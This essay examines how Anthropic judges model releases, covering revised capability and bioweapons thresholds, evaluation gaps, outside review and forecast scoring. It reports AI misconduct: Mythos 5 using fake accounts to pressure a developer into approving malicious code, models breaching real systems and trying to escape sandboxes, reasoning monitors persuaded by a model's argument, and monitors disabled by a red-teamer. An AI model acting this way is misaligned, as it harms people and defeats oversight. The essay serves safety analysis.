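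Anthropic describes the path more briefly in the Opus 4.8 card from May. Experts document their findings, the company asks for internal feedback, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. The description leaves out the stress testers and the chief executive, although the practice may have changed less than the wording.

The threshold had also changed, and now covered models that could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.8 fell below it, mainly because its abilities were between those of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, which the company had already assessed. Comparing two models is easier than judging one in isolation, but the conclusion depends on the earlier model having been judged correctly.

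That shortcut was not available for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of a model that advanced the frontier in September. Anthropic concluded that the model was still well below its human researchers and engineers, and that it was speeding up the company's research in line with existing trends. METR's outside testing was consistent with this conclusion. The dispute continued with the next model in November, when Mowshowitz (2026) used the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here" for the section on this judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

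### What a threshold means

Anthropic has a second threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns help with developing new ones. Between the Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 cards, it changed the definition:

| | Earlier wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Helps "significantly" | Stands in for scarce human experts |
| Whom it helps | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Well-resourced teams that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists |
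| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Compared with | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The objection is that the new wording raises the threshold, so a model below it might still have crossed the old one. Suppose a model halves the time an expert team needs but can't replace a specialist the team lacks. It would arguably help "significantly" but not meet the new definition. This matters for Opus 4.8 because Anthropic thinks the model gives limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but is uncertain how much it might speed up those who already have the expertise.

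Anthropic calls the change a clarification of what it had always meant. It believes that its past arguments that a model was below the old threshold would also show that the model was below the new one. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because if the new threshold is higher, every model below the old one is also below the new one. Anthropic would need to show the reverse, that a model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one.

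Anthropic judged Mythos Preview under the old wording and found it below the threshold. This is indirect evidence that Opus 4.8 is below it too, if Opus 4.8 is no more capable. The objection has more force for later and stronger models, which Anthropic has judged only under the new wording.

The new definition covers less extreme harm than the old one, but it is also more specific about the comparison, so the change was not simply a loosening. Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether the help in the same trial was significant. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by judging the next few models under both definitions and publishing both answers.

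The indirect argument depends on comparing Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview, and for that comparison Anthropic ran only automated tests, with no new human trials or expert testing. Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two of these tests. Anthropic thinks one result is misleading because the grading script wrongly marked down a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview, and it judged that neither result meant materially more danger. Both judgements may well be correct, but surprising results usually get more scrutiny than expected ones, so a grading error that favoured the expected ranking might have gone unnoticed.

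Anthropic had already changed a warning threshold in the Opus 4.6 card. In one trial, PhD-level experts wrote a laboratory protocol with the model's help, and graders counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, an average below 4.5 would have been an important warning sign. After more analysis and advice from experts, Anthropic lowered the threshold to 1.8, so a model had to help people much more before it raised concern.

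The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so changing the limit made no difference to the result. An earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, which is 1.1 above the old limit and 3.8 above the new one. That group had four days for the task, while the Opus 4.6 group had three, so the newer model's worse result may be due to having one less day.

### How a model acts where nobody has tested it

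When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it concluded that the model's misaligned behaviour was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". The incidents in cybersecurity tests, where models ran without their usual safeguards, later provided a partial check on that conclusion.

In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which Anthropic says was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. In four other incidents, Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it open. Mythos 5 was one of the four models involved.

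The pre-release card had reported Mythos 5's recklessness but not how serious it was. After the incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and noted that earlier cards had described both. But Anthropic acknowledged in its September analysis of the four incidents that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

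For that analysis, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could not be solved within the rules, and measured how often each model did something severely harmful. It also measured how often models tried to escape a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
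| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did severe harm about twice as often as Opus 4.8 in a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. This does not contradict the June finding that the two models were similar on average, because the June tests included no such exercise. Anthropic had never tried one before. It has now added one to its standard tests, but thinks other gaps probably remain.

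The percentages need some caution, because the AI system that ran the exercises was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often such situations arise in ordinary use. In every run with severe harm, the model had also expressed a correct belief that something in the situation was fake.

Anthropic had known about this kind of weakness in general. In its February report on Opus 4.6, it distinguished a model that consistently pursues a dangerous goal from one that does so only in certain situations. Anthropic wrote that its argument against the second possibility was weaker because it "depends more on the precise distribution of scenarios we test". The warning was correct, but the testers could not use it to work out which scenario was missing.

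Even explaining the incidents took more than one attempt. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* treated them as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have attacked real systems that they believed were simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief.

Researchers gathered part of the evidence by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with the clues altered. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw single outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model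 believed based only on what the model said.

A reviewing model can make the same mistake. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. The monitor lost its independence by reading that argument first, much as GPT-4 repeated doctors' diagnoses after reading them. Anthropic's live monitors, which block attempts to escape a sandbox, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

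Anthropic and the UK institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is that the newer models were trained better, and the other is that they recognised the test. More runs of the same test can't settle this, since both explanations predict good behaviour in it. They predict different behaviour when a model is convinced that its actions are real, and researchers can't safely test that with real targets.

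### Why methods that work elsewhere fail here

In most of the earlier cases, people could improve a process because they eventually learned who had been right. The fact-checking researchers at Google DeepMind could choose a confidence limit of 62% because they had an answer key for every sentence. Anthropic has no set of past models known to be able or unable to replace a researcher, so it can't use the same method to decide how many yes answers in a staff survey should count as a warning.

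An incident provides some feedback, but only about one kind of mistake. If a company releases a dangerous model, the harm may eventually become visible, but a company that holds back a harmless one may never find out that the delay was unnecessary.

Reviewers also can't tell whether their corrections help. In the clinical studies, researchers could count how many errors the overrides fixed and how many they introduced. Anthropic made similar corrections when it reclassified five survey answers and discounted two test results. All seven may have been right, but nobody can count how many were.

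Agreement is also hard to interpret. Suppose 16 reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. The chance that more than half of them are wrong is only about 0.15%. But if they all rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being wrong, there is a 20% chance that they are all wrong. Independent reviewers with this accuracy would be unanimous only about 3% of the time, so unanimity suggests either that the question was easy or that the reviewers have something in common. In the Opus 4.6 survey, the split was 11 to 5 until Anthropic contacted the five in the minority.

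The 16 employees worked at the same company and judged the same model, often with similar tools. The tests were not fully independent of the model either. Under time pressure, staff used Opus 4.6 to find faults in the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could interfere with its own evaluation this way, but did not consider the risk significant, partly because it had found no dangerous goals in Opus 4.6. That reason is somewhat circular if any of the tests for dangerous goals depended on the model's work.

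The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar difficulty in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). Experiments can check much of empirical alignment research. Conceptual research, such as judging whether an argument for a model's safety is sound, is harder to evaluate because neither experiments nor formal proofs settle it. If AI systems did this work, people might not be able to tell good work from work that only looks good. Most release judgements are conceptual in this sense.

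Carlsmith replies that research which can be checked may improve research which is harder to check. If AI systems can safely do the empirical work, they may produce better tools for overseeing models and understanding how they work, which people can then use on the harder questions. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are AI agents that work on the easier kind of problem. Their task has a measurable result, so they can try many ideas and keep the ones that score well. An agent asked whether Mythos 5 was safe to release would have no score for comparing its answers.

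The September analysis partly supports Carlsmith's reply. Researchers altered transcripts and counted how often the model changed course, and the results helped overturn an explanation based on reading the model's reasoning. But they could use this method only because they already knew which transcripts to examine.

### Reviewers from outside the company

An outside reviewer can reduce the problem of shared assumptions, but still has no answer key. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR used an unredacted version of the report and other material from Anthropic to judge whether the report gave enough information and whether its reasoning was rigorous. METR found that the evidence was generally presented clearly, but that more analysis would help in some places.

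Such a review can find gaps in an argument, but a clear, well-reasoned report may still rest on tests that left out the important situation. METR also received its version on 3 March, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, so its comments could improve only the next decision.

Outside testers who did have access before the release had little time. According to Mowshowitz, the UK institute had three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6. Apollo Research did not have enough time to reach a formal assessment, given how often the model's output contained statements that it was being tested.

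METR has also done a kind of review that produces a clear result. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI model to test the company's monitors. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort, but they would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

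Anthropic can check whether a monitor catches an intruder, so it can fix a weakness and repeat the test. A review of a risk report has no comparable test to repeat. Outside reviewers could therefore be most useful when they turn part of the company's argument into something they can test, instead of only judging how well the company argues it.

Access has since improved in at least one case. For the four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can extend it. Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed the August risk report for METR, had no such access. Such access lets reviewers look for problems the company has not noticed. But people who work on AI safety at different organisations often read the same research and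 use similar tests, so reviewers may still share some of the company's assumptions.

### Written dissent, forecasts and auditors

Companies could also publish their internal disagreements. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is a precedent, since Anthropic released it with an internal review by two other employees and an independent review by METR. Published dissent lets readers see which parts of a conclusion are disputed, even if they can't tell who is right, and later events may bear it out. In the case of the Opus 4.6 survey, Mowshowitz could criticise the follow-up only because Anthropic had published the original split along with the final count.

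Those records would be more useful if they included forecasts. Before a release, each reviewer could write down the probability of a specific event within a fixed period, such as the model gaining unauthorised access to a real system. Once the period was over, anyone could score the forecast:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. Scoring this way gives part of an open-ended judgement a delayed answer key.

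It takes a long time to tell good reviewers from bad ones by their forecasts of rare events. Suppose the true probability of an incident is 10% for each release. One reviewer always says 10% and another always says 2%. The second reviewer has the lower squared error when nothing happens, 0.0004 against 0.01, and nothing happens in about nine releases out of ten. The first reviewer has the lower error on average, 0.090 against 0.096, but it could take dozens of releases to see the difference.

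Reviewers would learn faster from questions with less extreme probabilities. They could forecast the results of tests that other people design after the release. Before the Mythos 5 launch, for instance, Anthropic's staff could have predicted how the model would compare with Opus 4.8 on an outsider's new scenarios. If they had expected the two to be about equal, the later result of 82% against 39% would have been useful feedback.

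The wording of a forecast has to stay fixed until someone scores it. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. It gave no number or date, and by May it was using a different threshold, so nobody can now say whether the forecast was good.

Under the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies are also to have outside auditors. Without having to judge whether a model is safe, auditors could check whether a company fixed its thresholds before seeing the results, whether it followed up yes and no answers in the same way, and whether the internal critics' objections reached the person who decided. They could also keep the forecasts so that the company could not change them later.

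All of this would make a company's account of its decision more reliable, but following a process correctly is not enough if the process leaves something out. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had carried out its planned tests on Mythos 5 would probably have found little wrong in June, because the plan did not include the exercise that later exposed the problem.
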